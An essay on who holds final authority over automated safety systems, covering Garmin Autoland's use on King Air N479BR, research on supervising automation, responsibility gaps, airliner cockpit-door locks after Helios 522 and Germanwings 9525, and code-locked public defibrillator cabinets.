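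A reader replying to Ryan in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* criticised the crew but gave a better defence of their actions in the first few minutes. If a mask had leaked and a pilot had fainted, Autoland, already running, would still have landed the aircraft. The reader thought this precaution a little conservative at 23,000 feet but sensible as a drill.

The reader objected to the rest of the flight. By the reader's account, Autoland kept an unpressurised aircraft at 18,000 feet for ten minutes while it crossed the mountains, then took another six minutes to descend to 10,000. A crew could have turned west, toward lower ground, and descended almost at once. The reader called the crew's choice a "moral hazard", meaning that having Autoland tempts pilots to give up their own job too early. AOPA's tracking data also show the aircraft level at 18,000 feet over high ground, which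 supports at least that part of the criticism.

In *He Says, She Says* (Casey and Casey), a married couple who train pilots disagree. Joe Casey writes that he has run thousands of pressure-loss exercises, and that the pilots who cope best take hold of the controls before using the automation, while those who cope worst go straight for the buttons. He suspects that this crew would have been fine without Autoland and refuses to call the flight a save. He worries more that other pilots will learn to push a button when in trouble.

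Deanna Casey defends the decision because only the two people in the cockpit had the information, and they were under stress. She probably would not have made the same decision herself. She tells her students that once the mask is on, the emergency is over, because a pilot who can breathe and think can nearly always land. She expects future training to teach crews to switch Autoland off, choose their own runway and make their own calls. The Caseys largely agree about what a fit crew should do next time, but they differ over how harshly to judge this one.

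The AvBrief commentary *So Who's Really in Charge Here?* called the pilots "passengers by choice". That seems a little unfair to people who say they were monitoring the system throughout, but the value of their monitoring depends on how reliable the system was and how well they could have detected a failure.

### A standard set for pilots already lost

Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades. The systems that do this, known as Category III, need double or triple redundancy in autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment, as well as suitably equipped airports. The safety target for airliners is no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours.

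Phil Straub of Garmin told The Air Current that meeting all these requirements would have put Autoland out of reach for most small aircraft. Garmin argued that Autoland should not have to meet them all, because it would take over after what Straub called a "post-catastrophic" event, when the pilot was already incapacitated and the chances of a good outcome were low. The FAA and its European counterpart generally agreed and accepted lower reliability for some parts of the design.

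Some invented figures show why this is reasonable and when it stops being reasonable. Suppose that Autoland, left alone, crashes once in 1,000 landings. If the only pilot is unconscious, a crash is otherwise almost certain, so Autoland saves about 999 flights in 1,000. But if a fit crew with the same loss of pressure would crash once in 10,000 flights, handing over to Autoland makes their flight ten times as dangerous.

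A watchful crew can reduce that danger by stepping in. Let f be the chance that Autoland goes wrong in a way that would cause a crash, r the share of such failures that the pilots catch and correct in time, and p the chance that they would crash if they flew the aircraft themselves. Leaving the system on is the safer choice only if

f·(1 − r) < p

If f is 1 in 1,000 and p is 1 in 10,000, r must be above 0.9, which means the pilots have to catch more than nine failures in ten. The crew of N479BR could reply that ice, mountains and an unexplained fault made p much higher than usual that day. If p was as high as 1 in 1,000, Autoland was as safe as they were, even with nobody watching it.

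Nobody outside Garmin and the regulators can put the real value of f into this formula. Straub declined to say which requirements the regulators had relaxed or what level of assurance the software had met, and the FAA gave no specifics either. The crew were choosing between flying the aircraft themselves and using Autoland, whose reliability they could not look up.

The relaxed standard also relies on Autoland being used rarely, because equipment that is safe enough as a last resort could become a noticeable source of accidents if crews used it routinely. Joe Casey estimates that equipped aircraft had flown about 250,000 hours by the end of 2025, with this one deployment. At that rate, and with the invented failure rate, Autoland would cause one crash in 250 million flight hours. If crews used it a hundred times as often, it would cause one in 2.5 million.

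The flight manual supplement for the King Air B200 restricts Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". The FAA told The Air Current that a partially incapacitated pilot may use it too. Pilots could easily have learned of broader uses elsewhere. When Garmin launched the system, AIN (2019) said it could also save a pilot caught in weather with no other safe option, and King Air magazine says it is designed to help in other emergencies.

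The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), published three months before the flight, doesn't mention Autoland, but its categories describe what happened. *Supervised* automation needs a pilot to monitor it, and its design must let that pilot recognise trouble and take over the task. *Alternative* automation can work unsupervised, though perhaps not in all conditions. Autoland has to work unsupervised when the pilot is unconscious. The crew of N479BR used it as supervised automation, although Garmin had not equipped it with everything a supervising pilot would want.

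### How well people catch a failing machine

Experiments on people who supervise automation give some idea of r, and most are discouraging. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. They caught about 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about a third when its reliability was constant, because its steady good performance had led them to stop checking.

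Pilots who are watching Autoland may still miss its failures. Victor and colleagues, in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), had 76 people drive on a test track in cars with very reliable automated steering and speed control. The drivers knew they had to supervise the automation. At the end of the drive, the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary object, which the automation did not avoid. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. If pilots missed Autoland's failures at that rate, leaving it on in the invented example would be nearly three times as dangerous as flying by hand.

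Professional pilots do better in some ways. Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step or recognising that an instrument had failed. A crew watching Autoland would depend on these mental skills, since they would have to notice a problem before they could correct it by hand.

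Taking over also takes time, and people differ greatly in how much they need. Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) measured 26 drivers in a simulator in non-emergency conditions, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after a request. A pilot at 18,000 feet usually has that long, but a pilot near the ground may not. At about 105 knots on a normal approach, an aircraft 200 feet up is roughly 20 seconds from the runway. Autoland will land even if a truck is parked there, and it won't prompt the pilot to take over.

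None of these experiments closely matches N479BR. It had a trained crew of two who had just had a fright, which tends to keep people alert. They had to watch for about half an hour, not through months of uneventful commuting. Their r was probably higher than the test-track drivers', but nobody knows whether it was above nine in ten.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader and more recent study, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person helped when the person was better at the task than the machine, and hurt when the machine was better. Most of the tasks were judgements made at a screen rather than in a cockpit, so the result is only suggestive here, but it counts against the assumption that a machine with a person watching it must be safer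 than either alone.

Some designers conclude that the human should have no role at all. Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, told The Air Current that automating every part of a function is generally safer because it gives people and machines fewer chances to misunderstand each other. Engine computers already work this way. Garmin took much the same approach with Autoland by assuming that the pilot was incapacitated, but the risk of misunderstanding returned when the pilots turned out to be awake.

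### What Garmin and the regulators have done

"I think we're learning from this event," Straub told The Air Current. Garmin said the people involved in activations would help it learn where it could improve the system. The FAA said it was investigating and might update training and procedures. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reported that the NTSB was still gathering information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation.

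Almost a year later, neither agency appears to have published findings, and Garmin does not seem to have announced a change to the system or its manual because of the flight. In October 2026 Daleo wrote that Autoland had passed this first test "with flying colors".

Joe Casey hopes the FAA will decide against any action against the pilots. It could do that and still publish what it learned about Autoland. Every other owner would benefit from knowing whether the prompts were clear, why the aircraft stayed so high for so long and what the crew could hear on the radio.

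### The rule that makes the pilot answerable

Under US rule 91.3, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general operating rules, but only as far as needed to deal with the emergency. The FAA may then ask for a written report. Whether it asked this crew for one is not public.

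The pilots may have broken at least one rule, although Joe Casey knows of none. Rule 91.9 requires pilots to keep to the limits in the flight manual, and the manual restricts Autoland to incapacitation. Because 91.9 belongs to the same set of rules as the emergency authority, that authority can excuse a breach of it if the emergency required one. Buffalo River relies on that authority. The weakest part of its argument is whether the emergency required a breach, since the crew had another autopilot and say they were fit to fly.

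Pilots' authority under the rule is of limited use without information about the system. The B200's manual supplement describes Autoland only in general terms, according to The Air Current, and does not mention that the system cannot go around. Its guidance on failures covers faults before departure and faults after an unintended activation. The Civil Aviation Authority had published the go-around limit 14 months before the flight, but in a notice to British pilots, controllers and airports that an American crew had little reason to read. It is also unclear whether any operator had trained its pilots to supervise the system.

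Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for whole flights, asked what information or capability a person needs before anyone can hold them accountable for an aircraft. By that test, the crew of N479BR had only some of what they needed. They could end the automatic flight with one press, but they could not take back control of only part of it, and they had little guidance on when to take back all of it.

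Under the rule, the pilot cannot rely on any of this in advance as an excuse. The Air Current concludes that if the landing had failed, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system properly. The FAA's framework also makes the manufacturer responsible for designing a system that is safe for the pilot behaviour and situations it can expect, and advises designers to consider what information and controls pilots need in unforeseen conditions. In 2020, it was perhaps hard to foresee that a conscious pilot would leave Autoland running. Now that this has happened, Garmin will find it harder to defend a gap in the manual after another such flight.

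### Blame that lands on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls what The Air Current predicts a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes cases where the public blames a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected without much warning, and the confused crew stalled the aircraft. Discussion afterwards focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on a design that had left them out of practice and then suddenly put them in charge.

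N479BR fits this description only in part. The King Air pilots had limited knowledge, as Elish would expect, but they could have taken back control at any moment and chose not to. The Air France crew, by contrast, was handed control at the worst moment without asking for it. The King Air pilots were also using the equipment outside the limit in its manual.

How fair it would have been to blame the pilots would have depended on what went wrong. If they had watched Autoland descend towards a truck on the runway and done nothing, most people would rightly have held them responsible, whatever the manual left out. But if a sudden fault had occurred just above the ground, and no document had told them to expect it, blaming them alone would have used them as a crumple zone.

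The flight also shows the reverse of Elish's pattern, with the machine getting the credit when things go well. Joe Casey complains that everyone heard that technology had saved the flight. If it had crashed, the story would probably have been mainly about the same two people.

### Is there anyone to answer at all?

Some philosophers worry, more radically, that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what certain machines do. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we hold people responsible for what they can foresee and control, but a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can act in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Neither of them therefore controls it in the relevant sense, and the machine itself cannot be held responsible.

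Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose such a weapon commits a war crime. Its programmers may have warned that it could go wrong, and they could not control what it later did. The officer who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

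Matthias's argument does not apply to Autoland, because Autoland does not learn in flight. It follows fixed rules, and its engineers can work out what it will do in a given situation. Straub says Garmin needed to be able to explain the algorithm that chooses airports. Sparrow's argument also fails for N479BR, because two people watched every step and had a working off switch.

The flight that Garmin designed Autoland for is a harder test. Suppose a passenger presses the button beside an unconscious pilot, and the aircraft lands on a mowing crew. The pilot knew nothing about it, and the passenger did the right thing. The case resembles one of Sparrow's, but identifiable people are answerable for the deaths. Garmin knew that Autoland cannot detect obstacles on a runway, and the regulators certified it anyway because the alternative was usually a crash. The people who accepted that risk can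 be asked to justify it. They may have a very good justification, in which case nobody is to blame for the deaths, even though these people are answerable for them.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a related reply to Sparrow in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They argue that the important question is whether the technology redistributes risk fairly, and that the public has a duty to regulate how companies design and build it. On those grounds, Autoland is fairly easy to justify when the pilot is unconscious, since it probably makes people on the ground safer too. It is harder to justify with a fit crew aboard, because other pilots and people at the airport then bear the risks of a machine that cannot see them, mainly to reduce the workload of two people who could have flown the approach.

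In another reply, *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish gaps in blame, in people's ability to explain their actions to one another, in public accountability, and in the duty to prevent harm beforehand. A case can have one of these gaps without the others. In the case of N479BR, there is no harm to assign blame for, but there is a gap in public accountability. The pilots have not explained themselves in public, Garmin has not published its reliability standard, and the FAA has not released its findings. A published report would close this gap.

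### A parachute that nobody can take back

Pilots had a similar argument about an earlier emergency system. Since 1998 Cirrus has sold small aircraft with a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground. Some pilots who used it could conceivably have landed normally, and other pilots criticised them much as they later criticised the King Air crew. The Air Current reports that Cirrus now credits the parachute with saving 270 lives since its first real use in 2002, and suggests that Autoland may come to seem just as normal.

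Once the parachute is out, the pilot cannot undo it or steer, so a critic can ask only whether pulling the handle was reasonable at that moment. With Autoland, the pilot can turn the system off at any time, so each minute of leaving it on is a new decision that somebody may later question. For example, a crew that was right to leave it on at 23,000 feet may have been wrong to leave it on at 10,000.

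The parachute also discourages casual use because it often wrecks the aircraft. Autoland left N479BR in good enough condition to fly home the next day. That is a great advantage for an owner, but it also removes one reason to hesitate before using the system. Most of the disruption that afternoon fell on the pilots waiting for the runway to reopen.

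## Airliner cockpit doors: an emergency code that the person inside can refuse

After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required large passenger aircraft to have cockpit doors that resist bullets, grenade fragments and forced entry. If the pilots collapse, an aircraft with Autoland can land itself, but on an airliner without such a system someone from the cabin has to get through that door to reach the controls. The rules therefore also require a means of emergency entry, which most airlines provide with a keypad outside the door and a switch inside.

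The pilot of a small private aircraft usually knows everyone aboard, so an emergency button there can work without a code. An airliner may carry 200 strangers, so its designers had to let a flight attendant into the cockpit while keeping a hijacker out, even one holding a knife to the attendant who knew the code.

### How the Airbus door works

The BEA, the French air accident investigator, describes the logic of one Airbus A320 cockpit door in its *Final Report* (2016) on the crash of Germanwings Flight 9525. Three electrical latches lock the door as soon as it closes. A switch between the pilots has positions marked UNLOCK, NORM and LOCK, and a spring returns it to NORM.

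| What happens outside | Nobody touches the switch | Someone selects UNLOCK | Someone selects LOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal code | Door stays locked | Door unlocks | Door stays locked; keypad disabled for 5 minutes |
| Emergency code | Door unlocks after 15 seconds, for 5 seconds | Door unlocks | Door stays locked; keypad disabled for 5 minutes |

The normal code only sounds a one-second buzzer in the cockpit. The pilots can check a camera view of the doorway before they move the switch. The emergency code, meant for cases such as a suspected collapse, sounds the buzzer for 15 seconds. If nobody responds, the door unlocks, and the person outside has five seconds to push it open before it locks again.

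If nobody in the cockpit responds, the door therefore stays shut after a normal code and opens after an emergency code. In the terms used earlier, the emergency code is authentication followed by a cancellation window, during which whoever is inside can cancel. The lock cannot check who that person is or whether they are well, so the design relies on anyone who uses the switch being a fit and well-meaning crew member.

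A pilot can select LOCK without waiting for a request, and each new selection restarts the five minutes for which the keypad is disabled. A pilot can therefore keep the door shut for the rest of the flight by selecting LOCK every five minutes. Selecting UNLOCK reverses a refusal at once. Airlines can choose their own settings, and the Airbus training material quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Q&A* (2015) gives a range of 5 to 20 minutes for how long the keypad stays disabled.

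If the locking system loses power, the door unlocks but stays closed. The designers evidently preferred that a fault let people in rather than trap the crew or shut out help.

### Helios 522: the right code, far too late

On 14 August 2005 a Boeing 737 of Helios Airways took off from Larnaca, Cyprus, for Athens with its cabin pressure control set to manual. The pilots did not notice, and the cabin air thinned as they climbed. According to the Greek accident investigators' *Aircraft Accident Report* (AAIASB, 2006), the oxygen masks dropped in the cabin seven minutes after take-off. The captain, confused by the warnings, talked to the airline's staff by radio for another six minutes. Then both pilots lost consciousness. The autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens, where it circled until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people aboard.

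One flight attendant did reach the controls. The cockpit voice recorder picked up two chimes at 08:48:31 (Universal Time), two more 20 seconds later, and then a continuous chime lasting 20 seconds. A click like the door opening followed a few seconds later. The investigators later operated the door of another 737 in flight, using both the normal and the emergency procedure, and the sounds matched the recording. They concluded that the attendant had opened the locked door with the emergency code. The pilot of a Greek fighter jet flying alongside saw the attendant sit down in the captain's empty seat.

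The left engine stopped at 08:49:50, within seconds of his entry. He made several Mayday calls, but nobody heard them because he had not pressed the transmit key. The right engine stopped ten minutes later, and the aircraft hit a hillside at 09:03.

Early press accounts differed. AVweb's *Helios Tragedy Compounded By Safety Measure* reported that at least two attendants had stayed awake but could not get through the door until an engine failure caused the aircraft's systems to unlock it. The recorded sequence contradicts this, because the code and the click came before the engine stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *A Cypriot Mayday Lost in the Air* also described two attendants, one of whom had been taking flying lessons, trying to save the aircraft. The investigators identified only one person who entered the cockpit, and he already held a commercial pilot's licence. Others may have been conscious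 for part of the flight, since three of the four portable oxygen bottles had probably been used.

It is less clear who knew the code. Under the airline's procedure for two incapacitated pilots, the senior attendant was to bang on the door and, if nobody answered, use the emergency panel. The man who got in was not the senior attendant. He must have known the code already or got it from someone during the flight, but the procedure does not show whether all four attendants had it.

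It is also unclear why he did not enter until more than two and a half hours after the masks dropped, which the investigators called "quite puzzling". The voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes, so nobody can say whether he or a colleague had tried the door earlier. In the attempt it recorded, the lock delayed him for about a minute.

That minute mattered little by then. The cabin crew had a much better opportunity earlier, during the six minutes when the masks were hanging in the cabin and the captain was still talking on the radio. An attendant who went in then could have told the pilots about the masks. The crew had a way through the door, but the airline's instructions did not say when to use it. They told attendants to put on a mask, sit down and wait for the aircraft to descend and level off, and did not cover an aircraft that kept climbing. According to the AAIASB, much of the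 industry had the same gap.

### Germanwings 9525: the danger was inside

Germanwings Flight 9525 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf on 24 March 2015 with 150 people aboard. Half an hour into the flight, the captain left the cockpit while the aircraft was over southern France and heading for the Alps. Twenty-six seconds after the door closed, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest altitude that could be selected.

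The co-pilot had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, which he had hidden from his employer. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, he had also selected an altitude of 100 feet several times while alone in the cockpit, during a descent that controllers had ordered. On that flight, the door opened within 14 seconds of the captain asking to come back in.

On the second flight, the buzzer for a normal request sounded at 09:34:31, almost four minutes into the descent. The co-pilot did not open the door. The recorder then picked up four calls on the cabin telephone, knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and, in the last two minutes, violent blows. The aircraft hit a mountain at 09:41:06, killing everyone aboard.

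The BEA's timed history lists no 15-second emergency signal. The co-pilot may have already disabled the keypad by refusing entry, but the history does not show whether anyone typed the emergency code. The buzzer had worked at 09:34:31. If the co-pilot refused entry just after that, the refusal would have expired about a minute and a half before the impact unless he renewed it.

If the door had lacked a refusal function, a captain who used the emergency code immediately could have been inside within half a minute, with the aircraft still at about 25,000 feet and about six minutes from the mountain. He would then have had to overcome the co-pilot. In 1999 the captain of EgyptAir Flight 990 got back into his cockpit after a relief co-pilot put the aircraft into a dive. The captain pulled on the controls while the co-pilot pushed. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, killing 217 people.

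Authentication worked as intended at Germanwings, in that everyone in the cockpit was entitled to be there. The airline had trained the co-pilot, and he held a valid medical certificate. An identity check cannot detect that an authorised person has become dangerous. Only someone who sees what that person is doing can detect it, and the captain, who did, was locked out of the cockpit.

### LH1140: an ill pilot who could still reach the switch

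On 17 February 2024 the captain of Lufthansa Flight LH1140, an Airbus A321 flying from Frankfurt to Seville, went to the toilet and left the co-pilot in charge. The co-pilot had a seizure and lost consciousness. For about ten minutes nobody was flying the aircraft, although the autopilot kept it steady.

The Spanish accident investigators' account became public in May 2025. When the captain came back to the cockpit door, he entered the normal code five times and got no answer. An attendant telephoned the cockpit, and the captain then typed the emergency code. The co-pilot, pale and sweating, opened the door himself before the timer ran out. The captain diverted to Madrid, where the co-pilot went to hospital. The co-pilot had had a seizure, caused by a condition that neither he nor the doctors who certified him had known about.

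Airbus designed the code for this sort of emergency, and it would presumably have worked. However, the co-pilot's recovery raises a doubt about the assumption behind the timer. He could operate the door but was not well enough to fly. Someone coming round from a seizure might select LOCK in confusion, and the system would treat this as a decision by a healthy crew.

The delay from making five normal requests is easier to fix. An airline could tell its crews to enter the emergency code after one unanswered request, or perhaps two. An unnecessary emergency request does very little harm, since a healthy pilot hears a buzzer and moves a switch. On LH1140, as on Helios 522, most of the known delay came before anybody entered the emergency code. Entering it earlier would reduce that delay without making the door weaker against hijackers.

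The emergency code would not have helped on the Germanwings flight, because the man inside the cockpit could refuse it. After the crash, investigators and airlines had to decide whether he should have been able to.

### What the German task force considered

Nine days after the Germanwings crash, the German transport minister and the airlines agreed to set up a task force. Its conclusions are in the German Aviation Association's *Task Force on Airline Safety* (2015). A subgroup chaired by Lufthansa examined cockpit doors. Its members came from other airlines, Airbus, government bodies, and pilots' and flight attendants' unions.

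The subgroup assumed that the most likely threat to a cockpit was still an outsider trying to get in. It judged each alternative by four criteria. A new design must not make it easier for terrorists or criminals to force their way in, and it must not add risks to flight safety. All German airlines should be able to adopt it in much the same form. It must also respect international law, in particular the principle that the people in the cockpit make the final decision on opening the door.

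Several of the alternatives would have removed the power to refuse. They included biometric identification (such as a fingerprint reader), a temporary code for a pilot who steps out, and a "super access code" that would have let pilots and cabin crew in whatever the person inside did. The subgroup also discussed unlocking the door remotely from the ground, making the door weaker, adding a second reinforced door, putting a toilet on the cockpit side, and adding another switch that would lock the door permanently.

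The task force recommended no short-term change to the lock and suggested that manufacturers study structural options for future aircraft. Its report does not explain why it rejected each alternative, but much of the reason was the fourth criterion, that the people in the cockpit must have the last word. This rules out any code or fingerprint that overrides them before anyone has weighed the risks. The international standard quoted by the BEA is narrower. It requires that pilots be able to lock and unlock the door from their seats, which does not obviously give them a right to shut out a colleague.

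There were good reasons to reject some of the options anyway. If the cabin crew knew a super code, a hijacker could get it by threatening any one of them. A fingerprint reader would limit the hijacker's targets to the pilots, but whenever the reader was needed, one pilot would be outside the cockpit, where a hijacker could reach them.

A fingerprint also proves only identity, not fitness to fly. On a JetBlue flight in March 2012, the captain began talking incoherently about religion, then left the cockpit. The co-pilot brought in an off-duty captain travelling as a passenger. The disturbed captain ran back and tried to enter his code but could not get in, and passengers held him down until the aircraft landed. An override for pilots might have let him back to the controls. The LOCK switch lets whoever is in the cockpit keep the other pilot out, whichever of them is dangerous.

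Remote unlocking would probably have been too slow to save the Germanwings flight. Air traffic controllers first queried the descent at 09:33:47 and got no reply. They declared an emergency at 09:40, about a minute before the crash. They could not tell whether the pilot was suicidal, the crew was unconscious or the radio was broken. Somebody in the cabin would have had about six minutes to reach them, explain what was happening and persuade them that the caller was not a hijacker.

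The temporary code is harder to dismiss. Only the pilot who stepped out would know it, and it would expire within minutes. It would have given the Germanwings captain a way back into the cockpit. A hijacker could still seize the pilot outside the toilet to get the code, but would have to know the pilot had it and act before it expired. The published report does not describe how the group weighed that risk.

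The French investigators, the BEA, reached a similar conclusion. They considered fingerprints, a key that the departing pilot would carry, and moving the reinforced door back so that the secure area included a toilet. They found that each option either weakened security or added cost while improving security little or not at all. The BEA wrote that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." Because it considered an attack from outside the greater threat, it made no recommendation about the door's design. All eleven of its recommendations dealt with pilots' health, the handling of medical information and related support.

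The toilet option does not quite fit that remark. With a toilet inside the secure area, a pilot would seldom need to cross the reinforced door during a flight, so a hijacker would have few chances to get in and a colleague would have few chances to lock the pilot out. The main drawback is commercial, because passengers lose a toilet. An airline may have good reasons to reject the option, but it does not weaken the door against attack.

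### A second person in the cockpit

A cheaper remedy was to keep the existing door but change the rules on who had to be in the cockpit. Three days after the crash, EASA, the European regulator, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent precautions. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would come in. Airlines in many countries already did this, and neither EASA nor the American FAA knew of any incident that it had caused.

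Under the rule, either person in the cockpit can open the door, whereas two-person control of weapons requires both people to act. An attendant can select UNLOCK or turn the mechanical handle on the inside, so a pilot who wanted to keep a colleague out would have to physically stop the attendant as well as work a switch. The BEA also thought that having someone else present might interrupt a suicidal person's narrowed thinking.

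The rule has limits. In 1994 the captain of a Royal Air Maroc aircraft flew it into the ground with the co-pilot beside him, and 44 people died. An attendant with no flight training would have even less chance of taking back the controls. The rule also puts one more person in the cockpit, and airlines need to screen and train the staff who fill this role.

The German Aviation Association's task force concluded in its 2015 report that the rule increased safety and that airlines should review it after a year. The pilots' and attendants' unions dissented and suggested that airlines could abolish it. A separate European task force also wanted to keep the rule, subject to review.

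The unions' view largely prevailed. In 2016 EASA revised its advice to let airlines decide whether to keep the rule, based on their own risk assessments. Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped it in 2017. They argued that the rule had not made flying safer and that the longer, more predictable door openings created a security risk.

Seven years later, the co-pilot of LH1140 was therefore alone when he had his seizure. An attendant in the cockpit could have called the captain back within seconds. The Spanish investigators recommended that EASA tell airlines about the incident so that they could reassess the risk of leaving one pilot alone.

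That request seems sensible. The debate in 2015 was mostly about suicide, which a second person in the cockpit might not prevent. The case for requiring a second person is stronger when a pilot falls ill, because the attendant only has to notice and open the door, not overpower anyone. An airline that still prefers to leave one pilot alone should be able to say how quickly its crews would discover a collapse.

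### Is an attack from outside still likelier?

The record since 2001 does not obviously support the assumption behind these decisions. Pilots alone behind reinforced doors have destroyed at least two airliners, while no outsider is known to have broken through such a door and crashed one. Besides Germanwings, the BEA lists a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight that crashed in Namibia in November 2013, killing 33 people. The co-pilot had gone to the toilet, someone set the autopilot to descend to the ground, and the recorder picked up repeated knocking on the door.

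But we cannot tell from this count how many hijackers the doors have deterred. People still try to break in. In June 2012, six men attacked the cockpit door of a Tianjin Airlines flight in China before passengers and crew overpowered them. Attacks from outside may be rare because the doors are strong, so their rarity is a poor reason to weaken the doors.

The decision depends on how likely each threat is, how many people each would kill, and how much the refusal function changes those odds. The LAM and Germanwings crashes killed 183 people in roughly the first twelve years of the new doors, or about 15 a year worldwide. The attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000. If the power to refuse prevents one attack on that scale every 200 years, it saves about as many lives a year as the two crashes took. If it prevents only attacks that kill the 200 people aboard one airliner, it has to prevent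 one about every 13 years to save that many.

These rough figures probably overstate the case for removing the function. They assume that an open door would have saved everyone on both flights, but EgyptAir 990 shows that it might not have. A pilot who knew that a colleague could return within 15 seconds might also choose a steeper dive.

The refusal function can therefore be worth keeping even if a pilot is now more likely than a hijacker to deliberately crash an airliner. The task force and the BEA may well be right about the lock, but neither published an estimate of how many attacks the refusal function prevents. The assumption is a much weaker reason to leave one pilot alone in the cockpit. A second person inside, or a toilet behind the reinforced door, would reduce the danger from a pilot while still letting the crew refuse a hijacker.

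## Public defibrillators: locked and unlocked cabinets

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a portable machine that gives an electric shock to someone whose heart has stopped pumping blood. AEDs are kept in places such as railway stations, gyms and village halls, and anyone may use one, even without training. Owners in the UK have registered more than 110,000 AEDs with The Circuit, the national defibrillator network, according to the British Heart Foundation's *Thank you for joining The Circuit*.

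An AED checks the patient's heart before it allows a shock but doesn't check who is using it. Many British AEDs are nevertheless kept in cabinets that open only with a code. These locks mostly protect the machines from thieves and vandals so that they are still there for the next patient, whereas the lock on an airliner's cockpit door keeps dangerous people away from the controls.

### What the machine checks

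When a rescuer switches on an AED, a recorded voice tells them to stick two pads on the patient's bare chest. The device reads the heart's electrical activity through the pads and checks mainly for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers and pumps no blood. A shock can stop the quivering and let a normal beat return, but it does not help a heart with no electrical activity, which needs chest compressions instead.

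If the device finds a rhythm that a shock could help, it charges and tells everyone to stand clear. On semi-automatic models the rescuer then presses a button to give the shock, while fully automatic models give it themselves. If the device finds no such rhythm, it tells the rescuer to continue compressions and checks again a few minutes later. The rescuer can withhold an advised shock but cannot give one that the device hasn't advised.

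*Initial Cardiac Rhythm and Rhythm Conversion Recorded by Public Access Defibrillators* (Hald, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) examined data from public AEDs in 559 Danish cardiac arrests. Only about a quarter of the patients had a shockable rhythm at the start. Of the patients with a shockable rhythm, 40% were alive after 30 days, compared with 5% of the rest.

A defibrillator's sensitivity is the share of shockable rhythms for which it advises a shock, and its specificity is the share of other rhythms for which it advises none. *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) analyzes 1,114 recordings from real emergencies in the Netherlands. Sensitivity was 99% for coarse ventricular fibrillation, the kind with large waves, and specificity was 98%.

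Public defibrillators in Paris missed more shockable rhythms than those in the Dutch study. In *Insufficient quality of public automated external defibrillator recordings*, Derkenne, Jost and colleagues (2020) recovered 182 recordings from devices by 12 manufacturers and found a sensitivity of 87.6% and a specificity of 99.5%. Part of the gap may arise because the Dutch team included only coarse waves, which are easier to recognise. In *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024) report that a newer model carried by Paris first responders did better, with a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of at least 99.3%. The American Heart Association's goals are a sensitivity above 90% for ventricular fibrillation and a specificity above 99% for a normal rhythm and above 95% for other rhythms that need no shock.

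If an AED misses a shockable rhythm, the patient can lose their best chance of survival. A needless shock usually matters less, because the patient is already in cardiac arrest. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man whose AED mistook a disturbance in the upper chambers of his heart for ventricular fibrillation and shocked him. Zijlstra's team found that 44 of 1,091 shock recommendations were wrong, mostly because of the operator's actions, and that only two of those shocks changed the heart's rhythm.

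Rescuers also fail to give shocks that the device advises. In the Dutch recordings, they did not deliver the shock in 33 cases and pressed the "off" button in eight more. The devices wrongly advised against a shock 26 times. Zijlstra and colleagues think fully automatic models could prevent most of the errors they saw, which is an argument for giving the person at the scene less to do.

Checking who the user is would add very little protection against wrongful shocks. If someone stuck the pads on a healthy friend as a prank, the device would deliver a shock only if it misread a normal heartbeat. Didon and colleagues found no such error, but their patients were in cardiac arrest and the recordings included only 16 analyses of a normal rhythm. The device's rhythm check does not prevent theft, which is why some owners want a lock.

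### How the code works and how it fails

Most public AEDs in England are in locked cabinets with a four-digit code, according to NHS England's *Accessing Community Public Access Defibrillators (CPADs)*. But in Wales, 57% of public devices are in unlocked cabinets, according to *Missing in Action* (Starling, Hardyman and colleagues, 2024).

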